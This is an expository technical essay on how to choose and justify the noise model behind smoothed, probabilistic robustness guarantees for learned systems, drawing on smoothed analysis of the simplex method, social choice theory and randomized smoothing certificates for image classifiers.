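# Choosing a Meaningful Perturbation Model for Specifications of Learned Systems

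## What a smoothed guarantee says and where the noise enters

A learned system is a program, such as an image classifier or a chatbot, that gets its behavior from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is hard to tell from its code how it will act on an unfamiliar input, so people who rely on it write a specification. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) define a specification as "a mathematical expression of a desirable system behavior". In practice, it is a condition that can be checked on each run, with a pass or a fail as the result.

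Sometimes the check is pure arithmetic. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from another. The network picks one of five commands, such as "hard left", and a formula gives a value of zero or more whenever the network has violated a stated safety property. No such formula exists for free text, so *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a yes/no verdict on each response from a judge, which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator.

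The strictest specification requires the condition to hold on every input. Learned systems seldom meet it, and a single counterexample doesn't show how often the system fails. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, and that limiting the probability of failure is therefore enough. In a smoothed guarantee, this probability comes from random changes to the input, and someone has to decide which changes can occur and how likely each one is.

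### The formula

A smoothed guarantee has this form:

$$\text{for every } x \in X: \quad \Pr_{x' \sim K_s(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\text{the system fails on } x'\right] \le \delta, \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\alpha.$$

$X$ is the set of allowed starting inputs. $K$ is the perturbation model, which gives a distribution over changed inputs $x'$ for each starting input $x$. The scale $s$ sets how large the changes are; for Gaussian noise on pixels, it is the standard deviation. $\delta$ is the highest failure probability the guarantee permits, and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence of the statistical test behind it. For example, a guarantee might be that, for each of 200 photographs of stop signs, the classifier misreads the sign at most 1% of the time under random pixel noise of standard deviation 0.1, with 95% confidence in that limit.

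The formula is a special case of a probabilistic specification, which *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) defines as a condition on a network's outputs that must hold for every input distribution in a stated set. The paper's examples include noisy sensors and a self-driving car that must handle uncertainty about pedestrians. For a smoothed guarantee, the set contains one distribution for each starting input.

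Some systems are themselves random. A language model usually draws each word at random from a distribution, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. The probability in the formula then covers both the changes to the input and the model's draws. Nazeri and colleagues study the case in which the prompt stays fixed and all the randomness comes from the model.

### Average case, smoothed case and worst case

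Suppose a classifier has to recognize stop signs. There are three allowed starting photographs, and the perturbation model turns each into one of 100 equally likely variations. All the numbers are invented.

| Starting photograph | Share of real use | Variations that fail, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 0 |
| Dusk | 9% | 1 |
| Snow | 1% | 8 |

In the average case, the starting photograph is random too. The failure probability is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0017, or 0.17%, so the classifier looks excellent. The smoothed case averages only over variations of the worst starting photograph, the one with snow, which gives 8%. The worst case ignores how likely each variation is, so a single failure at dusk is enough for the classifier to fail.

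With δ at 5%, this classifier passes the average-case test but fails the smoothed test. If engineers retrain it until only two snow variations fail, the smoothed figure drops to 2% and the classifier passes the smoothed test. It still fails the worst-case test, which allows no failing variations.

Changing $K$ can also change the smoothed figure for the original classifier. Suppose the eight failing snow variations are the ones with the heaviest flakes. A perturbation model that makes these variations rare, with a combined probability of 1%, lowers the smoothed figure to 1%. One that makes them common, at 40%, raises it to 40%. The worst-case verdict stays the same because it doesn't depend on how likely the variations are.

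The idea of combining a worst starting point with random variation comes from the study of algorithms. Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, write the three cases side by side for an algorithm whose running time on input $x$ is $T(x)$:

$$\max_x T(x), \qquad \mathbf{E}_r\, T(r), \qquad \max_x \mathbf{E}_r\, T(x + \sigma \lVert x\rVert r).$$

These are the worst, average and smoothed cases, with $r$ a random input or random noise and $\sigma$ the scale. At $\sigma = 0$ the smoothed formula becomes the worst case. As $\sigma$ grows, the noise outweighs the starting input $x$ and the result depends less and less on $x$, as in the average case. Changing the scale therefore changes the kind of claim the guarantee makes, as well as how difficult it is to meet.

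Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives two reasons for wanting the mixture. It can escape bad inputs that are isolated among good ones, and it avoids fitting an algorithm too closely to one assumed distribution of inputs. The second advantage is only partial. Spielman and Teng's objection to average-case analysis, that a bound under one distribution "says little" about performance under another, also applies to $K$. But the smoothed form makes an assumption only about the short step from $x$ to $x'$, and none about how often each starting input comes up.

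Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, applied a similar compromise to training classifiers. Their loss penalizes the classifier only if the probability of an error, under a chosen distribution of changes, exceeds a tolerance, whereas a worst-case loss penalizes it if any permitted change causes an error. They assume that a few rare changes cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case training. Because they average the loss over the training data, the error probability may exceed the tolerance for some starting inputs, which a smoothed guarantee does not allow.

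### Three statements that are easy to confuse

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model's output stays correct when its input comes from the perturbation model. For the snow photograph above, it is 92%. It describes the deployed model, unmodified. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, contrasts the usual security question of whether an adversarial example (a slightly changed input that causes an error) exists with probabilistic robustness, which measures what proportion of the changed inputs are adversarial. Zhao also defines a global version that averages over starting inputs, which is the average case again. A smoothed guarantee means that probabilistic robustness is at least $1-\delta$ at every allowed starting input.

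A model can do well on this measure and badly against an attacker. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that worst-case robustness never exceeds probabilistic robustness if the random changes stay within the limits set for the attacker. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of robustness, along with accuracy on unchanged inputs, for 229 models on seven datasets. Training against worst-case attacks usually also raised probabilistic robustness, but somewhat reduced accuracy on unchanged inputs. Training for random changes kept that accuracy higher but left models less robust to attacks.

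Randomized smoothing uses the same kind of random change to guarantee a classifier's answer against every small change, including those an attacker selects. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) take a base classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, that returns the class $f$ gives most often on copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. They prove that the answer of $g$ stays the same under every change smaller than a certified radius, which grows with the scale of the noise and with how consistently $f$ gives the top class. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, they certified 49% accuracy against all changes of length below 0.5, enough to shift a single pixel by about half its range.

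The proof covers the smoothed classifier $g$, not the base classifier $f$. If a company certifies $g$ but ships $f$, perhaps because it is faster, the certificate does not apply to its product. The smoothed classifier is slower because it has to classify many noisy copies of each image. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image using 100,000 copies, though a plain prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. Zhao explicitly separates randomized smoothing from probabilistic robustness because randomized smoothing aims to establish a safe radius. Its noise is a tool for the proof and need not resemble anything a camera produces, whereas the noise in a smoothed guarantee is part of the claim.

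Spielman and Teng's smoothed analysis explains why algorithms such as the simplex method run fast in practice even though they are very slow in the worst case. It usually bounds an expected running time through a proof about a known algorithm. A smoothed guarantee follows the same order, first choosing the worst starting input and then changing it at random, but applies it to a failure probability that testers mostly have to measure.

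### What the formula leaves open

Anyone who writes such a guarantee has to choose $X$, $K$, $s$, $\delta$ and $\alpha$. The choices of $\delta$ and $\alpha$ are fairly easy to defend, since $\delta$ is a decision about acceptable risk and $\alpha$ is a statistical convention. The choice of $X$ deserves more scrutiny than it gets, because removing the snow photograph from the example lowers the smoothed figure from 8% to 1% without any change to the classifier.

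$K$ and its scale are the hardest to justify. According to Wang and colleagues, every study since Webb and colleagues first formally defined probabilistic robustness has assumed a fixed and known distribution of changes. Gaussian and uniform noise are common, but Wang and colleagues call them merely illustrative. They say the assessor is supposed to pick a distribution for each application and support it with evidence, which they consider often infeasible. Berrada and colleagues likewise note that the precise noise distribution is usually unknown.

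So a critic can fairly complain that the choice of $K$ is arbitrary, and that a developer with enough freedom over it could make almost any system pass. A partial reply is that worst-case guarantees also require a choice of which changes an attacker may make and how large they can be. But a smoothed guarantee also needs a weight for every change within those limits, and the heavy snowflakes show how much can depend on the weights. The better reply is that $K$ is explicit, so a critic who dislikes it can run the same test with another one and publish the difference.

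### From trials to a bound

Testers can rarely calculate the failure probability of a large model, so they estimate it. They fix a starting input, draw variations independently from $K$, run the system on each and count the failures. The Clopper–Pearson bound converts this count into an upper limit on the true probability. The bound is exact in the sense that the limit is correct with at least the stated confidence for any number of trials. Many simpler formulas rely on approximations that become inaccurate when failures are rare.

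With no failures the calculation takes one line. If the true failure probability is $p$, the chance of 1,000 independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^{1000}$. For 95% confidence, find the $p$ at which that chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.0030.$$

A system that fails more than 0.3% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 trials. Cohen and colleagues use the same formula to put a lower limit of $\alpha^{1/n}$ on the probability of the top class when all $n$ noisy copies agree. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which splits α between an upper and a lower limit and gives an upper limit of 0.37% for the same 1,000 trials. A single failure in 1,000 raises the one-sided limit to about 0.47%.

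Lowering the failure limit $\delta$ takes many more trials than raising the confidence level. At a limit of 0.3%, moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the number of clean trials needed from 1,000 to about 2,300. Lowering the limit to 0.01% at 95% confidence raises it to about 30,000. A clean record also doesn't show that failures are impossible, since a system that fails on one in 10,000 variations has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. Webb and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures by splitting it into a chain of more common events, but Cohen and colleagues chose not to use that method because it appeared to lack a formal high-confidence guarantee.

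The calculation above covers one starting input, but the formula must hold for all of them. For a short list, we can divide α among the entries. With 50 starting inputs, each gets an α of 0.001, and 1,000 clean trials on each give 95% confidence that all 50 failure probabilities are below about 0.69%. This takes 50,000 runs, and the limit is more than twice as high as for a single input.

If $X$ is every photograph of a stop sign or every possible prompt, sampling alone cannot cover it. Berrada and colleagues prove their specifications mathematically for whole sets of input distributions, but they work with small image networks whose internals they can inspect. Chaudhary and colleagues argue that such methods do not scale to modern language models and need access to parameters that companies keep private. Their own procedure draws independent prompts from a distribution, counts the acceptable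 responses and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval. The result bounds the failure rate across that distribution, which is an average-case claim about the starting prompt. To make a claim about every starting prompt, a tester has to list the prompts and test each one.

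## Deciding what the noise stands for

The formula works with any perturbation model, so it doesn't determine which one to use. Before comparing Gaussian noise with uniform noise, the person writing the guarantee has to decide what the random changes represent. Gaussian noise on a photograph of a stop sign could model camera sensor grain or an attacker who can tamper with the image only roughly, or it could be a step in a proof and model nothing. The measured failure rate is the same in each case, but it supports different conclusions.

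### Four possible meanings

The noise can imitate a real source of variation. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski name two in *Robust Optimization* (2009): people measure or estimate data inexactly, and they carry out computed plans inexactly. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas note in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) that small shocks shift voters' preferences, and that even asking voters about their preferences can shift them. If the perturbation model matches its source, the failure probability is a forecast, so 1% means that about one in every 100 encounters with that starting input will go wrong.

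A forecast needs a lot of evidence. Ben-Tal and colleagues set three conditions for treating uncertain data as random: the variation must really be random, someone must be able to identify its distribution, and users must accept a probabilistic promise. They think call centers and e-mail systems can meet these conditions, because they serve many people over long periods and the promise describes the share who will be dissatisfied. They are more doubtful about pension funds, since each customer has only one retirement. They also warn that identifying a general distribution over many variables usually takes an unrealistic number of observations.

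The direction of the noise also matters. For a planning problem with fixed but imperfectly known data, Ben-Tal and colleagues argue that we can perhaps describe how recorded numbers scatter around the true ones. They doubt that it makes sense to speak of a distribution of true numbers around the recorded ones. A smoothed guarantee needs only the scatter of recorded inputs around a true one. But testers usually start from a recorded photograph, which already contains sensor noise. Adding independent noise of the same size raises the total standard deviation to about 1.4 times the camera's own.

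Noise can also stand for an attacker's lack of precision. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, describes the adversary as a manipulator who can control people's votes only probabilistically. Brunsch and Röglin (2011), in *Improved Smoothed Analysis of Multiobjective Optimization*, quantify this precision. Their adversary picks a probability density that never exceeds φ for each number in the input. With φ = 10, the adversary can at best confine a number to an interval of length 0.1, and with φ = 1,000 to one of length 0.001.

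On this reading, the guarantee limits how often a single attempt succeeds, provided the attacker's aim is no more precise than the noise scale assumes. It gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success.

Testers can also add noise that doesn't represent any real source, to find out whether failures are isolated points or fill whole regions. If the failure probability is low around every starting input, then no starting input sits in the middle of a region of failures. This result describes how failures are arranged, and drawing conclusions about failures in use requires assuming that real inputs aren't especially likely to fall on the isolated failures. That assumption can be false when real inputs share a structure that the noise destroys.

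Finally, noise can be a tool used in a proof or a program, as in randomized smoothing. The conclusion then applies only to the system that adds the noise.

### The simplex method

The longest argument about what noise represents concerns the simplex method, the algorithm that smoothed analysis was first developed to explain. The method solves linear programs, which are problems of finding the best value of a linear total under linear limits. For example, a factory might need to decide how much of each product to make with its stocks of labor and material. The limits enclose a many-sided solid. The method moves from corner to neighboring corner, using a pivot rule to choose the next one and improving the total until no neighboring corner is better.

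In practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the linear program. But for almost every deterministic pivot rule, mathematicians have built programs on which the number of steps grows exponentially. Average-case results from the 1970s and 1980s gave polynomial bounds for random programs, but random programs look very different from the ones people solve.

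Spielman and Teng let an adversary choose every coefficient and limit in a linear program, then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. They proved that the simplex method with the shadow-vertex pivot rule has an expected running time polynomial in the number of variables, the number of constraints and 1/σ. Intuitively, the method progresses slowly around nearly flat corners, and random noise makes such corners unlikely.

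The best current bound on the number of steps, which Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, report from earlier work by two of them, is proportional to

$$\sigma^{-1/2}\, d^{11/4} (\log n)^{7/4}$$

for $d$ variables and $n$ constraints. Making the noise 100 times larger lowers this bound by a factor of ten.

Spielman and Teng offered two readings of the noise. In the first, it represents noise already present in the data, since most real problems come from data that is "inherently noisy". In the second, it shows that failures are isolated, so one must be "unlucky" to choose an input on which a method with low smoothed complexity does badly. They also raised a difficulty with Gaussian noise, which is that it replaces every zero in the program with a small number. It also eliminates degenerate programs, in which more constraints than necessary meet at one corner.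 They suggested two alternatives that keep zeros at zero, either changing only the non-zero entries or multiplying each entry by a random factor close to 1.

### What the critics object to

Bach and colleagues first consider the problem of zeros. In most practical linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero. A typical constraint in a program with 10,000 variables would therefore involve fewer than ten of them, but adding Gaussian noise makes it involve all 10,000. The probability of drawing a program as sparse as real ones is therefore zero. The known bad programs are also sparse, so a theorem about dense programs can't show whether they are isolated among the sparse ones.

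Noise that leaves zeros alone seems the obvious repair, but Bach and colleagues show that it fails for at least one well-known pivot rule. Their example is the Klee–Minty program, whose solid is a slightly squashed cube in $d$ dimensions:

$$\text{maximize } x_d \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le x_1 \le 1, \quad \varepsilon x_{j-1} \le x_j \le 1 - \varepsilon x_{j-1} \ \text{ for } j = 2, \dots, d.$$

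Bland's rule, which always picks the eligible variable with the lowest index, takes exponentially many steps here for any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2. The proof doesn't require the copies of $\varepsilon$ to be equal, so we can set $\varepsilon$ to 1/4 and add a small amount of noise to every non-zero entry. Each copy of $\varepsilon$ changes slightly but stays in the range, so the rule still takes exponentially many steps, even if the noise doesn't shrink as the program grows. Multiplying the entries by random factors doesn't prevent this either, for the same reason.

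The example is a bad case for Bland's rule, but Spielman and Teng proved their theorem for the shadow-vertex rule, so a similar theorem could still hold for sparse programs under that rule. According to Bach and colleagues, though, nobody has proposed another sparse model.

Their next objection is to treating σ as rounding or imprecise data. The bound improves as the noise grows, which seems to imply that users should record their data less precisely. Software manuals instead tell users to enter whole numbers where possible and otherwise to keep as many digits as the computer allows, because careless rounding can make a set of constraints numerically unstable and slow the solver. The contradiction is weaker than it looks, since the theorem bounds the time for the worst program and does not imply that any particular real program gets faster with noise. But smoothed analysis was meant to explain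 ordinary practice, and practitioners see the reverse of what it suggests here.

A third objection is that the noise changes each entry independently. Bach and colleagues borrow an example from a book by Ben-Tal and colleagues. It uses PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint has coefficients such as −15.79081 and −84.644257. Ben-Tal and colleagues took the published optimal solution and changed these coefficients at random by up to 0.1% each. In 1,000 trials, the solution violated the constraint about half the time. Bach and colleagues give the average violation as 150% of the constraint's right-hand side, but the book gives 125%, and 18% of the samples exceeded 150%. With the worst combination of changes, the violation reaches 450%.

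The two groups draw opposite conclusions from this experiment. Ben-Tal and colleagues think the coefficients describe devices and forecasts that nobody knows to more than three or four digits, so they consider the 0.1% changes realistic and the published solution unsafe. Bach and colleagues assume that PILOT4's builders formulated it properly. They infer that the coefficients depend on one another in ways that independent changes destroy, so they consider the noise unrealistic. Settling the disagreement would require finding out where the coefficients came from, which the experiment doesn't show. The experiment also tests whether an old solution remains valid, not how many steps the simplex method takes on the changed program.

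Bach and colleagues complain more generally that the mathematics fits several meanings people have given σ: the isolation of bad inputs, the rounding of numbers in a computer, or errors of measurement and other stray influences. They consider this flexibility a weakness in a scientific theory. In their view, the assumptions serve mathematical simplicity and don't trace back to observations.

The general objection that the choice of noise is arbitrary also applies to smoothed guarantees. Suppose a developer describes pixel noise as "sensor noise" in a safety report, then calls it "a general robustness test" when a critic asks for sensor measurements. No evidence could refute a guarantee if its meaning can change like this. Publishing the formula for the noise doesn't help, because the formula is the same under both descriptions.

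### What can be said for smoothed analysis

Spielman and Teng claimed less than their critics sometimes suggest. They wrote that the simplex method was far from completely understood, and they hoped their analysis would provide intuition for why it is fast. Bach and colleagues themselves call smoothed analysis a breakthrough that led to sound theorems, and they reuse its proof techniques.

The trouble with zeros is also specific to certain problems. Brunsch and Röglin study choices with several goals, such as finding a train journey that is cheap and fast and has few changes. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option is at least as good on every goal and better on one. In the worst case, the number of such options grows exponentially, so a full list would be useless. Brunsch and Röglin prove that the expected number stays polynomial even when the adversary can set chosen coefficients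 to exactly zero.

Keeping the zeros weakens the bound. With three goals, two of which have noisy coefficients, and $n$ yes/no decisions, the bound for noise with a single peak grows as $n^4$ without fixed zeros and as $n^{14}$ with them. But the result covers every density below the limit φ, so nobody has to justify choosing a Gaussian in particular.

Brunsch and Röglin also say that the noise can represent measurement errors, rounding errors, and other influences that we cannot quantify but have no reason to think are adversarial. This assumption is reasonable for many inputs and much weaker than claiming to know their distribution. However, a smoothed guarantee needs a specific noise scale, and the assumption does not justify any particular one.

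### Fixing the assumptions first

As an alternative, Bach and colleagues propose what they call by-the-book analysis. Researchers first establish how people implement the algorithm and what real inputs look like, then turn these observations into mathematical assumptions, and only then prove a bound. They may not prove a bound in terms of a convenient quantity and afterwards look for reasons why that quantity should be small in practice.

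For the simplex method, they read the source code of two open-source solvers, Glop and HiGHS, studied the manuals of two commercial ones, Gurobi and MOSEK, and interviewed developers. They found that solvers accept answers that violate a constraint slightly, usually by up to about 10⁻⁶, and deliberately add random noise of about this size to the problem to help the method when it gets stuck. Their theorem therefore models noise that the software itself adds. This noise changes the limits of the constraints but not the coefficients, so a sparse program stays sparse.

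Up to a logarithmic term, their bound on the expected number of steps is

$$d^{1.5} \ln n \,\sqrt{M/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted violation and $M$ is the average width of the set of allowed solutions, measured in random directions. Because the bound depends on $M$, they measured it on two collections of test problems. In the newer collection, most problems had an $M$ below that of a cube with sides of length 1. In the older one, the widths were often larger, and the researchers suspect poor scaling but haven't confirmed it.

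They acknowledge the gaps that remain. Real solvers draw their noise from a uniform distribution, but the proof needs an exponential one. HiGHS adds its initial noise to the objective instead of the limits, and Glop leaves its version off by default. Few practitioners use the shadow-vertex rule, which the proof requires. The bound also suggests that a tolerance 100 times smaller could mean ten times as many steps, but they know of no report of such a large effect. They also departed from their own method by switching to $M$ after starting the proof, partly because it gave a stronger bound, though they then checked $M$ against data.

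So observation still leaves some choices, but it shows where each came from and how far it departs from practice. A developer can do something similar for a smoothed guarantee by recording the source of the noise, the evidence for it and its scale before running any test. This also answers the suspicion that the developer tried several perturbation models and published the one the system passed.

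### Proving a result for many kinds of noise

Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, avoid choosing a single distribution by proving theorems for a whole class of distributions.

Researchers in their field have also argued about unrealistic models of randomness. In Condorcet's voting paradox, three voters rank three candidates as a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. A majority then prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, so there is no overall favorite. Earlier researchers studied how often this happens if every ranking is equally likely, an assumption that drew much criticism. Xia instead lets an adversary give each voter any distribution from a permitted set. The main condition is that every distribution in the set gives every ranking at least a fixed positive probability. For any such set, as the number of voters grows, the adversary's highest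 achievable probability of a paradox either vanishes exponentially fast or does not vanish at all.

Flanigan and colleagues explain when noise helps, and two invented elections illustrate the point. In each, every voter has a 10% chance of swapping their ranking for a completely random one. If 10,000 voters start out exactly tied between two candidates, there is only about a 2% chance that they're still tied after the noise. If 9,999 voters start out divided equally among the three rankings in Condorcet's example, each majority shrinks from about 67% to about 65%, and the paradox almost certainly survives. Almost any noise breaks a tie because ties occupy a thin boundary, but paradoxes like Condorcet's fill a region, and an election deep inside that region stays there when the noise is small. The exact shape of the noise doesn't matter much in either case.

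This greatly weakens the charge of arbitrariness, but the class still has conditions. The bounds depend on the smallest probability that the noise assigns to any ranking. If this minimum falls by a factor of ten, the general bound of Flanigan and colleagues requires 1,000 times as many voters for the same assurance. Realistic noise tends to have a very small minimum, because a minor shock rarely makes someone reverse their whole ranking.

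They therefore also study the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates whose order changes multiplies a ranking's probability by a factor $\phi$ between 0 and 1. (This $\phi$ measures the amount of noise and is unrelated to the density limit above.) With six candidates and $\phi$ = 0.1, a complete reversal is 10¹⁵ times less likely than no change.

Under this noise, the voting rule matters a great deal. With six candidates, if $\phi$ drops from 1/5 to 1/10, doubling the number of voters keeps ties about as rare as before under plurality voting. Under the veto rule, where the candidate with the fewest last places wins, the minimum number of voters in the formula grows sixteenfold. All these results also assume that the noise affects each voter independently, and Bach and colleagues dispute the same kind of assumption for linear programs.

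Testers of learned systems can rarely copy this approach directly, because they measure failures under one perturbation model at a time and have no theorem about the shape of the failure region. Some guarantees hold for every distribution in a set, but their bounds are weaker.

### Criteria for a perturbation model

These disputes suggest five things to ask of a perturbation model.

- It should have a named source. The guarantee should state what the noise represents, and the developer should not change this after seeing the results. If the noise is only a test for isolated failures, the guarantee should say so and make no forecast.
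- It should preserve structure. Changed inputs should keep the features that real inputs share, including zeros and dependencies between parts. Where experts can easily tell the changed inputs from real ones, the noise is probably testing the system on inputs it will never meet.
- It should preserve the correct answer. If simulated snow covers the whole stop sign, there is no longer a right answer to give, and counting the response as a failure tells us nothing about the classifier. Linear programs don't have this problem, because each changed program has its own correct solution.
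- Its scale should come from measurement. For sensor noise, engineers can photograph the same sign many times and calculate how much each pixel varies. If there is nothing to measure, it is more honest to report the failure probability at several scales than to pick one.
- Testers should be able to sample from it. The Clopper–Pearson bound needs independent draws from the stated distribution. A collection of difficult cases that someone picked by hand does not qualify, but a program that produces random variations does, even if no formula describes them.

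How much each criterion matters depends on what the noise is for. Noise used in a proof doesn't need a realistic source, but noise used in a forecast must meet all five criteria. The criteria can also conflict. Independent Gaussian noise takes one line of code to sample, but it makes the zero coefficients in a linear program nonzero and ignores every dependency between coefficients. Only someone who knows those dependencies can write a perturbation model that preserves them, and for PILOT4 even the experts disagree about whether they exist.

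## Choosing noise for images

Gaussian pixel noise does badly on the criteria above. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 covers a photograph in heavy static that no working camera would produce. It also changes each pixel independently, even though neighboring pixels depend on each other. People still use it, mainly because randomized smoothing derives a certificate from it.

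### The Gaussian certificate

Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every channel value of a photograph $x$ (the red, green and blue of each pixel). Suppose the base classifier $f$ labels these noisy copies "stop sign" with probability $p > 1/2$. If an attacker adds a fixed change $\delta$ to the photograph, the noisy copies scatter around $x+\delta$ instead of $x$. Cohen and colleagues calculate how far the probability of "stop sign" can then fall.

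They start by comparing how likely a noisy image $z$ is before and after the attack:

$$\frac{\text{density of } z \text{ around } x+\delta}{\text{density of } z \text{ around } x} = \exp\left(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x) - \lVert\delta\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all channel values. The ratio depends on $z$ only through $\delta\cdot(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the attack. The further $z$ lies in that direction, the more likely the attack makes $z$.

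The proof uses only $p$ and no other information about $f$, so it must hold for the worst possible $f$. This classifier outputs "stop sign" on a set of images that has probability $p$ before the attack and the lowest possible probability afterwards. The set consists of the images with the lowest ratios, which are all the images on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ (a half-space). Any other set with probability $p$ replaces some of these images with ones that have higher ratios, so it has a higher probability after the attack.

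With a flat boundary, only the direction of the attack matters and the problem has one dimension. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. The boundary lies $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from $x$, and the attack moves the center $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma$ standard deviations toward it. The probability of "stop sign" is then at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

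As long as this exceeds one half, the smoothed classifier $g$ still answers "stop sign". That is the case whenever $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is below the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Cohen and colleagues also prove that, with two classes, nobody can certify a larger radius from $p$ alone, because the half-space classifier changes its prediction just beyond $R$.

For σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 0.58. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 channel values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.25 × √150,528, or about 97. The certificate covers changes up to length $R$, which is about 170 times shorter. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.58 alters each channel value by about 0.38 of a grey level, where a grey level is one of the 255 steps between black and white.

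| Change to the photograph | Length | Within R = 0.58? |
|---|---|---|
| One channel value by 140 grey levels | 0.55 | Yes |
| 1,000 channel values by 4 grey levels each | 0.50 | Yes |
| Every channel value by 1 grey level | 1.52 | No |
| Every channel value by 40% of the full range | 155 | No |

The certificate means that no change shorter than 0.58 can alter the answer of $g$ on this photograph, even if the attacker knows everything about $f$. It does not establish that the answer is right, or how $g$ would respond if the whole picture became one grey level brighter. The certificate covers only $g$, but the same count of noisy copies also shows that $f$ answers "stop sign" on 99% of them. If the photograph really shows a stop sign, that 99% is the probabilistic robustness of $f$ under this noise.

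### Choosing the scale

In practice, testers replace $p$ with a lower confidence limit from a finite sample, which caps the radius. If the classifier gives all 10,000 noisy copies the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.9993, so $R$ cannot exceed 3.2σ, or 0.80 at σ = 0.25. Using 100,000 copies raises the cap only to 0.95, so certifying much larger changes requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

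*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measures this trade-off on ImageNet using an earlier method in which a diffusion model (a type of image generator) removes most of the noise before classification. It also tests a system that picks σ separately for each image. The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one listed.

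| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, best σ | Sun and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | Sun and colleagues, σ = 1.0 | Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

The fixed scale of 0.5 did better than the per-image choice at the two smaller radii, but it certified no images at 2.0 because it cannot certify radii above 1.6. Per-image selection did better than an earlier adaptive method at radii of 0.5 to 1.5, but the earlier method certified more images at 2.0.

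Choosing σ for each image also creates a gap in the proof. A small attack might change which σ the system picks, and the certificate for the old σ would apply to a classifier the system is no longer using. Sun and colleagues close this gap by also smoothing the component that picks σ. They certify a radius within which its choice stays the same, and report the smaller of that radius and the classifier's own certified radius.

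Researchers pick all these scales to get the largest certificates, not to match the measured noise of a camera.

### What pixel noise reveals about small changes

Pixel noise can also tell us something about an ordinary, unsmoothed classifier. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, begin with a linear classifier, which separates two classes by a flat boundary. If it errs on a share μ of noisy copies, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is exactly

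$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If a linear classifier misclassifies μ = 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 channel values each, noise of this scale has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times that distance. Random noise spreads its length over thousands of directions, so it typically moves the image only about 0.1 toward or away from the decision boundary. An attacker can cause an error with a much smaller change by putting all of it in the direction of the boundary.

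The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula predicts real errors. For each test image, they found the σ at which a network erred on 1% of noisy copies, then used a standard attack to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks with ordinary training or training on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks. For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the linear prediction. The prediction was least accurate for the network trained against attacks, whose errors were further away than predicted.

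The fit was looser on some individual images. In one ImageNet example, a network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda image for a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a "poodle" error at distance 0.246, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for "poodle".

They also apply a theorem that, for any classifier whose error rate μ under Gaussian noise is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This distance equals the certified radius, since μ is $1-p$. It is an upper limit on how far a typical noisy copy is from an error of $f$, and a lower limit on how far the original image is from a change in the answer of $g$.

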